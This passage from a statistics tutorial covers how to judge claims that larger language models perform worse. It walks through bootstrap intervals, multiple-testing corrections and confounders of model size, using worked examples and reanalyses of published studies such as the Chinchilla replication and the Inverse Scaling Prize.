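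BCa helps with skewed distributions but can't compensate for a shortage of distinct resamples. In the running example, z₀ is 0 and a is −0.08, so the correction replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 1st and 95th. The interval stays at −3.4 to −1.6 because no resample gives an estimate outside it.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained three models with different seeds for each combination of settings and kept the best result. The lowest of three losses is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so keeping it lowers the reported loss most at the sizes whose runs vary most, which can change the shape of the curve. With three runs per combination, they might have been able to resample seeds instead. They also warn that nearly all their fits were sensitive to the range of points included, and that their intervals don't account for this.

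The next table shows how much the method matters for the same four scores.

| Method | 95% interval for the slope | Resamples with a falling slope |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, drawn jointly | −4.5 to −0.5 | 99% |
| Questions, drawn separately for each model | −5.0 to 0.0 | 97.5% |
| Questions jointly, plus a τ of 2 points | −5.1 to +0.1 | 97% |
| Sizes | −7.0 to +2.0 | 94% |
| Residuals | −4.0 to −1.0 | 100% |
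| Wild | −3.4 to −1.6 | 100% |
| Ordinary formula for a line | −7.5 to +2.5 | – |

### Testing a monotone trend

A bootstrap can also test whether the scores are compatible with a monotone decline. The resamples have to come from a world in which the decline is real, so the researcher shifts them first:

1. Use isotonic regression to find the declining sequence m closest to the observed scores p, and record D = Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − mᵢ)².
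2. Resample runs and questions, as in the hierarchical bootstrap, to get new scores p*.
3. Replace each p*ᵢ with p*ᵢ − pᵢ + cᵢ, where c is a sequence that never rises.
4. Find the declining sequence closest to these shifted scores and calculate its distance, D*.
5. Repeat B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of times D* is at least D)/(B + 1).

Without step 3, the resamples would scatter around the observed scores, including any reversal, and even a large reversal would look ordinary.

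The safe choice for c is a flat line, as in the earlier monotonicity test. With separate questions for each model, the p-value for the running example is again about 0.80. Using the fitted sequence m for c gives the test more power, and the p-value would be between 0.31 and 0.80. Neither version gives a reason to reject a decline.

Using m can go wrong if some sizes have the same expected accuracy. Andrews (2000) proved, in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap*, that the ordinary bootstrap can fail in this situation however much data there is. Suppose two models are equally good, but the researcher assumes that the larger one can't be better. The estimated drop is then the observed drop, or zero if the larger model scored higher. Over many studies, half of the estimates would be zero. But within a single study, the share of resamples that give zero is only 16% if the observed drop is one standard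 error, and 84% if there is a rise of the same size. A bigger benchmark shrinks both the observed gap and the standard error, so the problem remains.

Drawing fewer questions than the benchmark contains reduces the error. With draws of 50 questions instead of 300, the standard error is larger, so the observed drop falls from one standard error to 0.4, and 34% of resamples give zero. That is closer to the correct 50%, but the result depends on the draw size. The problem doesn't arise with a flat line for c, because the shifted scores have exactly equal expected values.

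To detect a decline, the researcher can also use a flat c, replace D with Bartholomew's statistic, and count how often the statistic in the shifted resamples reaches its observed value. If the models share questions, drawing those questions jointly for all models accounts for the correlations between scores.

### Subsamples and the Chinchilla replication

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to refit the curve to many random subsets of the data, each containing 90% of the points. The subsets overlap so much that the fits vary far less than fits to new data would.

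The delete-d jackknife corrects for this. If there are n points and each subset leaves out d of them, the standard error is

√((n − d)/d) × the standard deviation of the estimates.

For 90% subsets, the multiplier is √(0.9/0.1) = 3, so the raw spread is a third of the true standard error. For 80% subsets, the multiplier is 2, so the raw spread is half the true standard error. Leaving out each of the four scores in the running example in turn gives slopes of −2.5, −2.7, −2.9 and −1.0. Their standard deviation is 0.76, and multiplying by √(0.75/0.25) = √3 gives a standard error of 1.3, close to the 1.16 from the usual formula.

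The best-known dispute over intervals of this kind concerns the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Developers can use the law to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. One of the paper's three methods fitted the loss with the curve E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the parameter count and D the amount of training data in tokens. Under this fit, the best model size grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power β/(α + β). The paper reported a 10th-to-90th-percentile interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent, based on 100 random subsets that each contained 80% of the data.

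In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this fit using about 240 data points they reconstructed from a plot in the original paper. The published curve fitted those points badly. They calculated that such a narrow interval would need more than 600,000 training runs, whereas the original study probably had fewer than 500. Their own fit had α of about 0.35 and β of about 0.37, compared with the published 0.34 and 0.28. This gives an exponent of 0.51, in line with the roughly 0.5 from the original study's other two methods.

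Overlapping subsets can't explain most of the error. If precision grows with the square root of the number of runs, the interval was about 35 times too narrow, and the 80% subsets account for only a factor of two. Borgeaud replied that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made further improvements small enough for the program to treat as negligible. If the fits to the subsets also stopped early, they would have stayed close to each other, and the interval would have been narrow because of the early stopping, not because the data were precise.

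The replication supports the original advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate, but it doesn't show that the Chinchilla formula is right. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that more flexible methods fitted much better than the formula did.

### Why the share of resamples is not a probability

The last column of the table does not give the probability that performance really declines with size, because the same four scores can't give that claim three different probabilities (94%, 97% and 100%).

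Even with a sound bootstrap, the share of resamples with a falling slope is roughly one minus a one-sided p-value. In the running example, 99% of the joint question draws have a falling slope, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of just under 0.01. If the true slope is zero, the share is about equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so about one study in 40 would find a decline in more than 97.5% of its resamples by chance.

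The probability that a trend is real also depends on how common real trends are. Suppose performance declines with size on 100 of 1,000 tasks and is flat on the rest, and a real decline has an 80% chance of giving a share above 97.5%. Then 80 real declines and about 22 flat tasks would pass that threshold, so only 78% of the results that pass would be real. The share equals the probability of a real decline only if, roughly, every slope, including zero, was equally likely beforehand.

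Counting how many resamples have a given shape is even less reliable. The flattening series in the previous section (70%, 55%, 50% and 50%) never rises, but resampling the questions puts the largest model above the 8B model about half the time, so about half of the resamples are U-shaped. In the running example, the 8B model scores above the 2B model in 78% of resamples, so at most 22% of resamples decline at every step, even though the test of monotonicity found the scores compatible with a steady decline.

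## What changes when many tasks have been searched?

The p-values so far assume one task, chosen before anyone saw the scores. People who look for inverse scaling usually test many tasks and report those on which the large models did badly. If model size has no effect on a task, the scores of four model sizes will still fall with every increase in size one time in 24, by chance. Across 20 such tasks, the chance that at least one shows this pattern is 1 − (23/24)^20, or 57%.

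Multiplicity is this growth in false positives as the number of tests rises. Testing many tasks is only one source. A series of eight sizes contains 28 pairs of models, so testing every pair on 50 tasks takes 1,400 tests, and about 70 of them would have a p-value below 0.05 even if size made no difference. Trying several prompts, metrics or trend shapes adds more tests, and readers can't see the attempts a paper leaves out.

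In the running example, the decline has a two-sided p-value of 0.011 when the test uses the shared questions. If the researcher tested only this benchmark, that is fairly good evidence about the four checkpoints. The same four scores are weak evidence if this benchmark was the most striking of 20, because 20 flat tasks have a 20% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

### Why selected results shrink

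Searching also exaggerates the size of an effect. The gap between the smallest and largest models in the example has a standard error of 3.1 points. If a researcher tests 20 flat tasks with that much noise, the worst-looking task will show a drop of about 5.8 points on average. Its expected drop on fresh questions is zero. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again.

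Real effects shrink too. Suppose that across all the tasks one might test, the largest model is better than the smallest by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between tasks. If both the true gaps and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true gap is

5 + w × (observed gap − 5), where w = 4²/(4² + 3.1²) = 0.62.

For the nine-point drop in the example, this gives an estimate of −3.7 points. Retraining adds noise to the measurement. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points, the estimate becomes −1.7 points. The task would probably still show inverse scaling, though much milder than in the plot.

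### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With eight tasks and a cut-off of 0.05, a result needs a p-value of at most 0.00625. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All the p-values before that one count as significant.

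The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. A researcher who reports 40 findings this way should expect at most about two to be false.

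In the next table, the running example is one of eight tasks. The other seven p-values are invented.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 (running example) | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
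| 8 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five tasks have a p-value below 0.05. Bonferroni keeps one of them, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The running example passes only Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a paper that makes a strong claim about each task. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few errors are tolerable because someone will check the list. Its guarantee covers the list as a whole, so a reader who picks out the three most surprising entries can't assume that 95% of those are real.

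Both methods need the right m, which is the number of tests in the whole search and not the number in the paper.

### 10,434 comparisons of vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues ran one of the largest searches for inverse scaling and published enough detail to show how much the choice of m matters. They tested 19 models from four families: six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, which divide into subtasks such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. There are 47 pairs of models within the same family, and 222 subtasks had at least 20 questions, so there were 47 × 222 = 10,434 comparisons.

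For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the number of questions that only the larger model got right from the number that only the smaller one got right. Using a threshold of five for this difference, they found 375 cases of inverse scaling.

A smaller model can easily come out a net five questions ahead by luck. If two models are equally good, the smaller one will lead by five or more 21% of the time when they disagree on 25 questions, and 31% of the time when they disagree on 100. The actual share of cases, 3.6%, is far lower because the larger model is usually better. The count of 375 is therefore weak evidence of how often models really get worse.

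McNemar's test takes the number of disagreements into account. Like Page's test, it ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is like a fair coin toss. If b is the number of questions that only the smaller model got right and c is the number that only the larger one got right, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses. In the running example, where we assumed b = 57 and c = 30 for the smallest and largest models, the p-value is about 0.003.

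The same net count can be strong or weak evidence. On a set of photosynthesis diagrams, the 14B InternVL model beat the 30B one by five questions to none, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. On mechanics of materials, the 4B Gemma model beat the 12B one by 73 to 68, which is also a net count of five, but the p-value is 0.37.

| How Saxena and colleagues counted | Results favouring the smaller model |
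|---|---|
| Net count of at least five | 375 |
| McNemar p-value below 0.05, uncorrected | 133 |
| After Benjamini-Hochberg over the 375 cases | 54 |
| After Benjamini-Hochberg over all 10,434 comparisons | 16 |

A comparison needs a net count of at least five to reach 0.05, so the 133 that reached it are the total for the whole search. If every pair of models had been equally good, up to 522 comparisons (5%) would have reached it. Some of the 133 may still be real, because the larger model was truly better in many comparisons, and those rarely produce a false positive in this direction. But the uncorrected count isn't enough to distinguish real reversals from luck.

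The figure of 54 comes from using the wrong number of comparisons (m), 375 instead of 10,434. The 375 are the cases in which the smaller model did best, so their p-values are low partly because of how the researchers chose them. Correcting for 375 comparisons allows p-values up to 0.0072, and 10,434 comparisons of equally good models could produce about 75 that low. Correcting for all 10,434 allows p-values only up to about 0.00008, and fewer than one of the 16 results that pass should be false.

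Saxena and colleagues report all these numbers and call the p-values exploratory, because they chose the cases using the same data and because the many comparisons overlap. They also ran the test in the other direction. After correction over the full search, 2,478 comparisons favoured the larger model, about 155 times as many as favoured the smaller.

The overlap also matters for the 16. Applying the cut-off to the published counts shows that they come from only ten low scores. In four, the 30B InternVL model loses to smaller models at picking the real photograph out of four images. In three others, the largest Qwen model loses to smaller ones on questions about driving scenes. If either score is low because of one bad training run or a quirk of that checkpoint, several results disappear together. Overlap can also break the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, which holds for independent tests and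 some kinds of positive dependence. A low score for a middle-sized model makes it lose to smaller models but makes larger models look better, so those comparisons are negatively dependent. Holm's procedure works under any dependence and would keep ten of the 16.

These ten or 16 results are convincing as claims about checkpoints. Some of the large models score far below chance. In a rerun, the 30B InternVL model chose the real photograph only 2.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This suggests a systematic error like the one on Hindsight Neglect.

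These cases are much weaker evidence of a trend with size. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller was ahead by five or more in nine of 666 comparisons, and never in InternVL, the family with the most sizes. They also report that 87% of the 171 curves containing a case are non-monotone, and liken this to the U-shapes found in language models. But noise makes nearly every curve with six or eight points non-monotone, so the 87% is not evidence of a U-shape. It does show that steady declines were rare, since Molmo's 20 two-point curves can't change direction, which leaves only two or three steady declines among the other 151.

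### Replication and reruns

Thirteen subtasks had at least one case in three or more of the four families, and Saxena and colleagues see this as evidence that the tasks themselves cause the reversals. If each family's cases had fallen on subtasks at random, about four subtasks would have had a case in at least three families. This estimate is based on the published lists, which contain cases on 76 subtasks for InternVL, 54 for Qwen, 21 for Gemma and 20 for Molmo.

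Thirteen is well above four, so some of the agreement is probably real. But some may come from the case rule, which requires a net count of at least five questions. That is a gap of 25 points on a subtask with 20 questions but less than half a point on one with 1,109. All four families answered the same questions, so a large subtask could more easily produce cases in several families. The best replication is Multi-view Reasoning, a BLINK subtask about whether a camera moved left or right, which produced cases in all four families.

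The researchers also reran six of the ten strongest cases on different computers. The questions and prompts were the same, and each model always chose its most likely next word, so the net counts should not have changed. But they moved by up to 11 in either direction, and in one jigsaw comparison the count fell from 36 to 25. Of the 375 cases, 259 have a net count of ten or less, so a shift of 11 would erase any of them, though the average shift may be smaller for weaker cases.

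In the six strong cases, the smaller model stayed ahead in every rerun, including 11 with the answer options in a different order. The six net counts totaled 189 both before and after the plain reruns, so there was no sign of regression to the mean. But the reruns used the same questions and checkpoints, so they couldn't show whether the gaps would shrink on new questions or after retraining.

### Testing a finding on the problems that suggested it

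Correcting for multiple tests can't help if the problems are selected using the same data as the test. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), the average score of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) was more than five points higher than that of large models (at least 70 billion), with a mean gap of 28.4 points. Hakim then compared small and large models on the same 115 problems and found p-values below 0.001 for all five benchmarks.

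Those p-values have no evidential value, because the problems were selected for the small models' lead. The paper calls the 115 positive gaps a sign of "systematic rather than sporadic degradation", but the selection rule guarantees that every gap is positive.

Noise could produce some of this pattern even if large models were truly better on every problem. Suppose large models have a 75% chance of solving each problem and small models have a 65% chance. The paper reports 10 small models and 11 large ones, and each model gives only one answer per problem, so the observed gap on one problem has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Small models would then lead by more than five points on about 23% of problems, and their average lead on those problems would be 17 points. The paper's own list contains only four models with at least 70 billion parameters, and with only four large models the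 noise would be greater still.

This shows that a list of problems with large gaps in favour of small models can come from data in which no problem truly has such a gap. It doesn't predict the 7.7%, because real benchmarks include many problems that nearly every model solves or fails. Some of the 115 problems may still have a real gap, but testing this would require answers that weren't used to choose them.

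Hakim supports the finding with a negative correlation between model size and accuracy, and by noting that four model families show the pattern on all five benchmarks. Both analyses use the chosen problems and the models whose answers helped to choose them, so neither is independent of the selection. The paper also notes that its main tests would survive a Bonferroni correction for the 18 tests it reports, but that correction does not account for the search through 1,485 problems.

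### What the brevity experiment can repair

Hakim thinks large models fail on these problems because they write too much. To test this, Hakim had seven models answer the 115 problems again under a normal prompt, a prompt asking for a brief answer, and a prompt asking for the answer alone. With the normal prompt, the three small models scored 84.4% and the four large ones 40.2%. With the brief prompt, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, so the gap fell from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On the mathematics and science benchmarks GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models moved ahead.

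This design is better than the previous comparison because only the prompt changed. The instruction clearly worked, cutting the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. If the gain is real, it is useful to anyone deploying these models on such problems.

But regression to the mean predicts a change in the same direction. Hakim selected these problems partly because large models failed them under the normal prompt, and any new wording retests every model on them. Even if brevity has no effect, large models should do somewhat better on the retest and small ones somewhat worse. The reversals on two benchmarks are also consistent with this, since large models are usually better on unselected problems. The normal prompt can't serve as a control for this effect because Hakim used it to select the problems.

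Saxena and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the opposite instruction, asking vision-language models to reason step by step on all 375 cases. The median net count fell from eight to zero. The larger models gained 5.2 points on average and the smaller ones lost 3.9. Asking for less text and asking for more both shrank the gap, as one would expect if part of the shrinkage is unrelated to length, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

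Some of Hakim's results are hard to explain by regression to the mean alone. Selection should also have inflated the small models' scores, yet they fell by only 3.1 points. Unless brevity helped small models as well, this suggests that most answers were stable from one prompt to another. The gap on the reading test BoolQ didn't shrink at all. Brevity probably helped the large models, but likely by less than 26 points. Hakim also concedes that the large models were chosen for the experiment partly because they tended to overthink, so the 67% reduction in the gap is an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, also fall below the paper's threshold for a large model.

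There are no results for the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. If it raises large models' accuracy on the 115 but lowers it by a similar amount elsewhere, it mostly changes which problems they get wrong. Running it on a random sample of all 1,485 would show whether this happens. Running a neutral rewording of the normal prompt on the same 115 would measure regression to the mean directly. Neither experiment would show that small models are truly better on 7.7% of problems. Testing that claim requires either a new group of models or selecting the problems with half of the 31 models and checking the result on the other half.

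### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The design of the best-known search for inverse scaling addressed selection. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* invited the public to find tasks on which larger language models behave worse, on the theory that such tasks reveal flaws in what training rewards. One open question it listed was whether tasks that show inverse scaling on GPT-3 would also show it on other laboratories' models.

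Each entry needed at least 300 examples, and the organizers recommended about 1,000. Entrants also had to submit a plot of performance on GPT-3 models, which was weak evidence by itself because GPT-3 came in four sizes. If model size had no effect on performance in any of the 99 entries, about four would still have declined at every step by chance. Entrants could also try as many ideas as they liked before submitting one.

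The organizers therefore also ran the entries on private models that entrants couldn't test. McKenzie and colleagues explain that this guarded against examples that overfit to one series' quirks. Anthropic provided a series with eight sizes, plus versions with further training, and DeepMind provided Gopher, with six sizes, and Chinchilla, with four. Nobody had used these held-out series to find or choose the trend. A flat task that passed on GPT-3 by luck would have a 1 in 720 chance of declining at every step in Gopher.

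A panel of reviewers scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including importance, novelty and how well the examples covered the task. Two parts of the published rubric concern the evidence for a trend.

| Criterion | No prize | Accepted task | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trend on public models | flat, very bumpy or improving | approximately monotone decline | clear decline at every step |
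| Generality | no inverse scaling on private models | some public and some private models | all models tested |

The paper reports no significance test, and the rubric doesn't require one or define "approximately monotonic". Reviewers judged from the plots how straight and steep the decline was. The organizers made the final decisions and awarded 11 third prizes, four in the first round and seven in the second. They awarded no grand or second prizes, partly because many tasks didn't show serious enough real-world consequences.

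The held-out series probably strengthened the evidence for these results more than a formal test on GPT-3 would have. On Memo Trap, the task with altered quotations, performance fell with each increase in size in most series and ended below where it started in the other two, which is very hard to explain by luck. The evidence for Repetitive Algebra, another winner, was weaker. Performance got worse with size in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models but improved in PaLM, and most of the curves in two other series improved or were U-shaped.

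After the first round of the contest, the organizers sent entrants their results on the private models and let them improve their entries for the second, so the private series were no longer fully held out for those entries. Results for PaLM and GPT-4 arrived after the contest and were a cleaner test. Several trends turned upwards on those models.

The other gap is that the private models answered the entrants' own examples. An entrant who kept the examples that large GPT-3 models got wrong might see inverse scaling in the private models too, because large models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. The rubric partly covers this with a criterion on whether inverse scaling would appear if someone rebuilt the task from its description.

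### Alternatives to correction

Corrections for multiple testing work only when the number of tests, m, is known. Much of a real search is informal, such as trying a prompt, looking at a plot or dropping a metric, so no one can say what m was. Three designs do not require this count.

Preregistration means writing down the tasks, the models, the prompt, the direction and the test before collecting any scores. A researcher who names one main task needs no correction for it, whatever else the study explores, but a researcher who names eight still has to correct for all eight. Preregistration also fixes choices that can create a trend, as earlier sections showed, such as whether to drop the smallest model or where to put the trough of a U-shaped curve.

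Splitting the questions lets a researcher search freely in one half and test in the other, but it reduces power. In the running example, half the benchmark is 150 questions, and the standard error of the gap rises from 3.1 to 4.3 points. If the true drop is nine points, the test has a 67% chance of reaching a one-sided p-value of 0.05 in any one half and a 45% chance of doing so in both. A test on all 300 questions with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tasks would detect the drop 55% of the time. Correction is slightly better when the search covers 20 known tasks, and splitting is better when nobody knows how large the search was. As with the bootstrap, grouped questions should stay together, here in the same half.

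Both halves still come from the same checkpoints, so splitting supports only a claim about these models. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections have the same limit when the p-values come from individual questions, as in McNemar's test.

A held-out series addresses luck in training as well, because its models come from new runs. If the researcher fixes the task and the direction beforehand, four new sizes whose scores decline at every step give a valid one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, with no correction for the earlier search. Two such series give 1/576, or 0.0017, if luck in one is independent of luck in the other. Sharing questions between series weakens that assumption, because a sample that happens to be hard for large models can lower their scores in every series. The held-out models should therefore answer new questions, written or drawn by someone who hasn't seen which of the old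 ones produced the decline.

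## Is model size what drives the trend?

A decline that reappears in new models on new questions is probably real, but size may not be its cause. Released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, and a trend test can't show which difference causes the decline.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how much besides size can differ within one model family. The flagship models went through four stages of post-training (the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage), including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The team trained the smaller models by distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger one's outputs, because this gave better results for a tenth of the computing time. The architecture differs too, since the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models use the same parameters to read tokens in and write them out, while the larger dense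 models use separate ones. Every model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 0.6B model got about 60,000 tokens per parameter and the 32B model about 1,100.

Suppose the running example came from a family like this, with reinforcement learning for the 32B model and distillation for the other three. The switch in training method alone accounts for 82% of the variation in the four scores, compared with 70% for a straight line in log size. More questions or retraining wouldn't separate the two explanations, because every new 32B model would also be trained with reinforcement learning. It could still be true that models trained with this recipe get worse with size, since the recipe includes the switch. Showing that size is responsible would require distilling a 32B model or training an 8B one with reinforcement learning.

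Release dates can also confound the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on test tasks can make scores look more predictable while adding an effect of time. If a developer releases its largest model last, it has had the most opportunity to train that model on material resembling the benchmark.

A controlled series removes most of these differences. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines a scaled model family as one whose members differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. Even controlled series differ in how training data changes with model size. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones got fewer tokens per parameter, while Cerebras-GPT kept the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Performance on a task that needs a lot of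 data per parameter could therefore get worse with size in Pythia and better in Cerebras-GPT. Controlled series also tend to be small and to lack post-training, so they are a poor guide to behaviours that post-training creates.

### Which size goes on the axis?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, so the model has two sizes. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters, the ones a token uses, influence the cost of running it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The table compares it with three dense models on MMLU and GSM8K, using scores from before post-training.

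| Qwen3 base model | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 73.0 | 87.8 |
| 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 76.9 | 89.8 |
| 14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 81.1 | 92.5 |
| 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 81.4 | 91.8 |

By total parameters, MMLU rises at every step and Kendall's tau is +1. By active parameters, the mixture-of-experts model goes from largest to smallest, the scores form a U, and tau is 0. GSM8K scores form an inverted U on one axis and a U on the other. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so with equal data it ranks the models in the same order as active parameters. None of these axes is right for every purpose, but a mixture-of-experts model shouldn't be treated as just another size in a dense series.

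The choice between total and active parameters still matters when every model is a mixture of experts. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on 125 billion tokens each, adding experts while keeping the width of the layers and the number of experts per token fixed. Training loss fell steadily, and scores on a trivia test and on HellaSwag kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell. Plotted against total parameters, GSM8K accuracy forms an inverted U, but plotted against active parameters it forms a vertical line, because these models all have the same number of active parameters. Adding experts also lowered the ratio of tokens to total parameters, and accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. The decline after the peak could therefore reflect either too many parameters or too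 little data for each parameter. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data might move the peak towards models with more experts.

Some researchers plot scores against pretraining loss, since models with the same loss often get similar scores. In the same study, however, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics than others with equal training loss. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code.

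### Tuning that favours large models

Before training a model, developers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much developers need to search for good ones. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random configurations, fitted a scaling law to the best losses, and checked it against well-tuned models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts were weak, and with 256 the forecasts became accurate.

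Small models needed the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four randomly chosen configurations would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. Light tuning thus tends to exaggerate improvement with size, and it can hide inverse scaling. If better tuning would have given the 0.5B model in the running example another three points, the line should fall by 3.4 points per fourfold increase in size instead of 2.5.

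A laboratory that starts from good settings may need far fewer than 256 tries, because the search covered very wide ranges, including learning rates that differed by a factor of 10,000. The experiment also measured the law for loss, and a good law for loss doesn't guarantee a good one for accuracy.

Good tuning didn't make distant forecasts reliable either. The researchers fitted several independent laws, each to 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther out, because a distant forecast depends mainly on the level at which the loss stops falling, and the estimates of that level varied greatly. "The scaling law is there, but the statistical power is not," they write. They had this problem when comparing two places to put a model's normalization layers. The fitted curves predicted that the design that did worse at the tested sizes would eventually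 overtake the other if each could level off at its own loss, but would never catch up if both had to level off at the same loss.

Lourie and colleagues also show how an error at one size affects a straight-line forecast, which is a weighted sum of the scores. In the running example, the forecast at 128 billion parameters uses weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from the smallest model to the largest. A three-point error at 32B therefore shifts the forecast by three points, while the same error at 2B has no effect.

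### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. They counted improvement as predictable if accuracy was close to a straight line after a transformation of the pretraining loss. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five shapes: inverse, non-monotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough, where performance stays flat and then rises sharply.

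The curves were sorted from plots, with no stated statistical rule and no model of the noise. A task with a smooth underlying trend but few questions could easily be labeled "noisy" or "trendless", so the 39% may understate how many underlying trends are smooth. The figure is better evidence that a researcher can't assume a regular curve for a new task.

They also compared ten tasks that appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in the first study and followed a clean scaling law in the second. The two versions differed in prompts, model architecture and the number of answer choices, which changed the score expected from guessing. BoolQ showed a trend across the wide range of losses in the first study, but the range in the second was too narrow to show it. A steady nine-point decline across the running example's sizes would likewise be hard to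 detect between two neighbouring sizes.

One of the ten tasks, SIQA, had a wrong answer key in the software used for at least some of the first study, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. When the key is wrong, a model can score lower because it has improved, so anyone who finds inverse scaling should check the key first.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and found that at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters accuracy Q follows

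−log Q = A/C^α,

where C is training compute. Their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by 2.0 points on average over 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. The two results are compatible, because Krajewski and colleagues used a tightly controlled series and a dozen popular benchmarks. Their formula also can't show inverse scaling.

For multiple-choice tests, they first subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale the result: Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random). With four options, 30% becomes 6.7%. One point of noise in the original score then changes the corrected score by a fifth, which is a large error on a log scale. They therefore fit only scores at least five points above chance. This is sensible for forecasting steady improvement, but it would remove the dip from a U-shaped trend that falls below chance. On Hindsight Neglect, where guessing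 gives 50%, the rule would remove three of PaLM's four scores and leave only the 88.3%.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate accuracy curves instead of fitting a fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of metric

The debate about emergent abilities was largely about whether the metric had created the trend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the "mirage" hypothesis.

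Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Four models get each token right 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, independently. Their scores are 0.1%, 1.3%, 10.7% and 59.9%, so steady improvement per token looks like a sudden jump. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer, because the first two models almost never get it right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether to call such an ability emergent.

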